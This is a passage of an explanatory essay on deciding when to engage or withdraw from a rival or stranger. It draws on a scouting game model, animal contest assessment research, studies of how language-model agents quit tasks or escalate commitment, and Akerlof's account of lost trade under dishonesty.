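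Suppose both have prepared the same option. The player who wins on a match will go ahead if the report is correct, but the other will go ahead only if its report is wrong. Every game they play therefore involves someone who has misread the other. If the two players' reports are correct with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the chance that they play in a given round is

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(1-q)+(1-p)q\big]$$

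With useless reports ($p=q=1/2$), they play in 25 percent of rounds. If both reports are right 90 percent of the time, they play in 9 percent, and with perfect reports they never play. But they can keep trying, so imperfect scouting delays the game more than it prevents it. At 9 percent a round, they have a 61 percent chance of playing within ten rounds.

Better scouting also changes who wins. If one player's reports are right 75 percent of the time and the other's 67 percent, the first player wins 60 percent of the games they play. If the first player were naive, it would expect to win 75 percent, because it would forget that the other player agrees to play only after a favorable report. Ignoring what a stranger's acceptance reveals is the same mistake.

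Being able to choose when to play is valuable too. If both players' reports are right two thirds of the time, each wins half the games. A player that can force the other to play wins 67 percent, and one that can also avoid games the other wants wins 80 percent. An agent should therefore be wary of a counterpart that can start the main game at any time but won't let the agent leave.

Kuhle's players scout each other's plans and differ in skill only at scouting. They also never leave for good. The reason to withdraw would be stronger if they differed in general skill, since that gap doesn't disappear when the players prepare again. If both sides could see who was better in a zero-sum game, the weaker would leave and no game would take place. In a trade, both can gain, so better information about each other may lead to more deals.

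### How animals decide to give up

Animals that fight over food, territory or mates have to decide when to withdraw, and biologists have two main accounts of how they decide. In the *sequential assessment model*, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published in 1983, rivals learn about each other's fighting ability through repeated displays or blows, and each gives up when it judges itself the weaker. Closely matched rivals should therefore fight longer and escalate further than unequal ones. Each round of the fight serves as a probe, much like each of the agent's practice problems.

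The alternative is *self-assessment*. In a *war of attrition*, an animal carries on until it reaches its own limit on energy or time, without estimating its rival's strength. The weaker animal usually reaches its limit first. In a variant, injuries from the rival also count towards the limit.

Phil Taylor and Robert Elwood showed that self-assessment can produce shorter fights between unequal rivals, a pattern researchers had long taken as proof of mutual assessment. When the gap in ability is large, the loser tends to be weak, and a weak loser reaches its limit sooner. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, a study of domestic pigs, describes their solution of looking at winners and losers separately. Both kinds of assessment predict longer fights when the loser is stronger. In a plain war of attrition, the winner's strength doesn't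 affect how long the fight lasts. Under mutual assessment, stronger winners should shorten fights because losers notice sooner that they are outmatched. But this pattern doesn't prove mutual assessment, since stronger winners' blows may also bring losers to their own limits faster.

Some cases that look like mutual assessment fail this test. According to Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, male orb-weaving spiders pause while grappling and stretch out their long front legs, apparently to compare them. But the winner's size had no effect on how long the contests lasted, so the males seemed to be judging only themselves.

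Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019), in *All by myself?*, combined studies of many species and found that, overall, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, while the winner's strength had no consistent effect. They concluded that most species follow war-of-attrition rules, but they also found that the animals' behaviour during contests often didn't fit the assumptions of those models. For instance, contests escalated more when rivals were closely matched, as the sequential assessment model predicts.

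*Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (Massote, Palaoro and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 species and found that the 22 that fight with weapons such as claws generally followed self-assessment. Among the 14 others, five seemed to use self-assessment, five mutual assessment and four neither. One might instead have expected animals to size each other up more carefully when a fight is dangerous. The study started from the database that Pinto and colleagues had built, so the two analyses aren't independent.

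Massote and colleagues suggest that the outside option explains this. In some fig wasps, a male that loses rarely gets to mate, so it gains almost nothing by withdrawing from a stronger rival. A male damselfly that leaves can find another territory or another way to mate, and some damselflies assess their rivals. This explanation fits the threshold formula, in which a poor outside option makes engaging worthwhile at worse odds, but they had no data on lifetime mating success to test it.

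Assessing a rival also uses effort that an animal could spend on fighting. *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap, 2014) models rivals that are either weak or strong, know their own type and choose how much effort to spend on finding out the other's. In the model, assessment is worthwhile only when it takes little effort compared with fighting. Some assessments, such as a tug of war, also reveal the assessor's own strength. When animals lose little by fighting relative to the value of the prize, weak animals gain from recognising strong rivals but also from hiding their own weakness. When fighting would lose them a lot, weak animals always withdraw, and strong ones gain by recognising and avoiding each other.

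Self-assessment does not explain every withdrawal. *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate* argues that displays without contact give a cleaner test, because the rivals don't build up enough costs for a personal limit to explain why one gives up. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap describe a jumping spider that seems to combine the two methods. An intruder first assesses a territory's resident and, if it judges itself stronger, switches to a war of attrition.

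An AI agent could do the same by probing first and then setting a fixed limit. The advantage of a fixed limit over any estimate of the counterpart is that the counterpart can't get the agent to abandon it by faking weakness.

### Setting the exit rule in advance

An exit rule should state the conditions for leaving, because permission to leave is usually not enough. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks, such as bank transfers, where the user's instructions left out something important. Another model scored the results for safety on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling the models they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them they must quit in four specific situations, such as when they couldn't rule out harm, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

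Given the specific instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72 percent of the tasks and its safety score more than doubled, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters never quit. All the tasks were designed to be risky, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model with these instructions would abandon a harmless one. The simulated sellers in TERMS-Bench are closer to a real counterpart, and most strong models kept bargaining with them when no deal was possible.

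A program is more reliable than an instruction for conditions that involve arithmetic. Liang and Xu found that models that accepted money-losing contracts justified them confidently without checking the arithmetic, and they recommend automatic profitability checks. A program can also enforce a cap on probes, a deadline and a limit on total losses.

The loss limit has to allow for luck. If the standard deviation is 100 dollars a game, as in the earlier example, an agent that leaves once it is down 30 dollars will eventually leave about four in five weak players. With a limit of about 1,150 dollars, it would leave only about one in ten, but it could lose that much to a strong player. When results are this noisy, the agent is better off basing its exit on moves or test questions and keeping the loss limit as a backup.

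A rule set in advance also protects against the *sunk cost* effect, the tendency to continue because of money already spent. If the agent has spent 3 dollars on probes and the probability of a weak player is 55 percent, it would lose another 80 cents on average by engaging, so it should leave.

Language models deciding alone seem to handle sunk costs well. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no sunk cost effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The largest shift was about 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. However, the test scenarios stated plainly that continuing had poor prospects, whereas an agent facing a stranger has to work that out for itself.

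Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, found that a model's willingness to keep funding a failing choice depends on the setting. They had OpenAI's o4-mini put $10 million into one of two company divisions, then divide another $20 million between the two. If its first choice had done badly, the model gave that division $4.65 million on average, slightly less than when someone else had made the first choice. But when two copies of the model decided as equals, they escalated their commitment to the failing division in 99 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent when one decided and the other advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades and whose career and savings depended on it. It gave that division 69 percent of the money on average.

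These results come from one old model, but they suggest that a single agent with a fixed rule may be safer than two agents talking each other into staying. They are also a reason not to tell an agent that its reputation depends on closing the deal.

The rule should be set before the interaction begins, because a model can become more confident as it works. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked through long coding tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates before a task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, although the difference wasn't always significant.

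### When everyone refuses strangers

Refusing a stranger is often sensible for one agent but harmful when many do it. Suppose 70 percent of strangers are honest. An honest trade earns each side 10 dollars, and being cheated costs the agent 14. Trading with a stranger is worth 2.80 on average, so the agent should accept. Now suppose honest traders become wary and refuse 40 percent of offers, while cheats still accept all of them. Only 58 percent of willing traders are then honest, and the agent just breaks even. If honest traders become any more cautious, the agent should refuse too, which makes the pool worse for everyone else.

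Akerlof counts lost trade as the main cost of dishonesty. Victims lose what the cheats take, but honest buyers and sellers also lose the trades they no longer make. In his car market, no cars are sold, and the average loss per car is half of what the average car is worth to its owner.

Trade then tends to shrink to deals between people who already know each other. Akerlof quotes a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who gave credit to anyone who anchored regularly in the bay, but thought twice about a stranger. A reliable newcomer has no record and can't build one unless someone is willing to lose money while finding out who pays. Cotton-ginning companies in Iran did this when they began lending to farmers. They expected large losses from unpaid debts in the first few years, until they knew the local borrowers.
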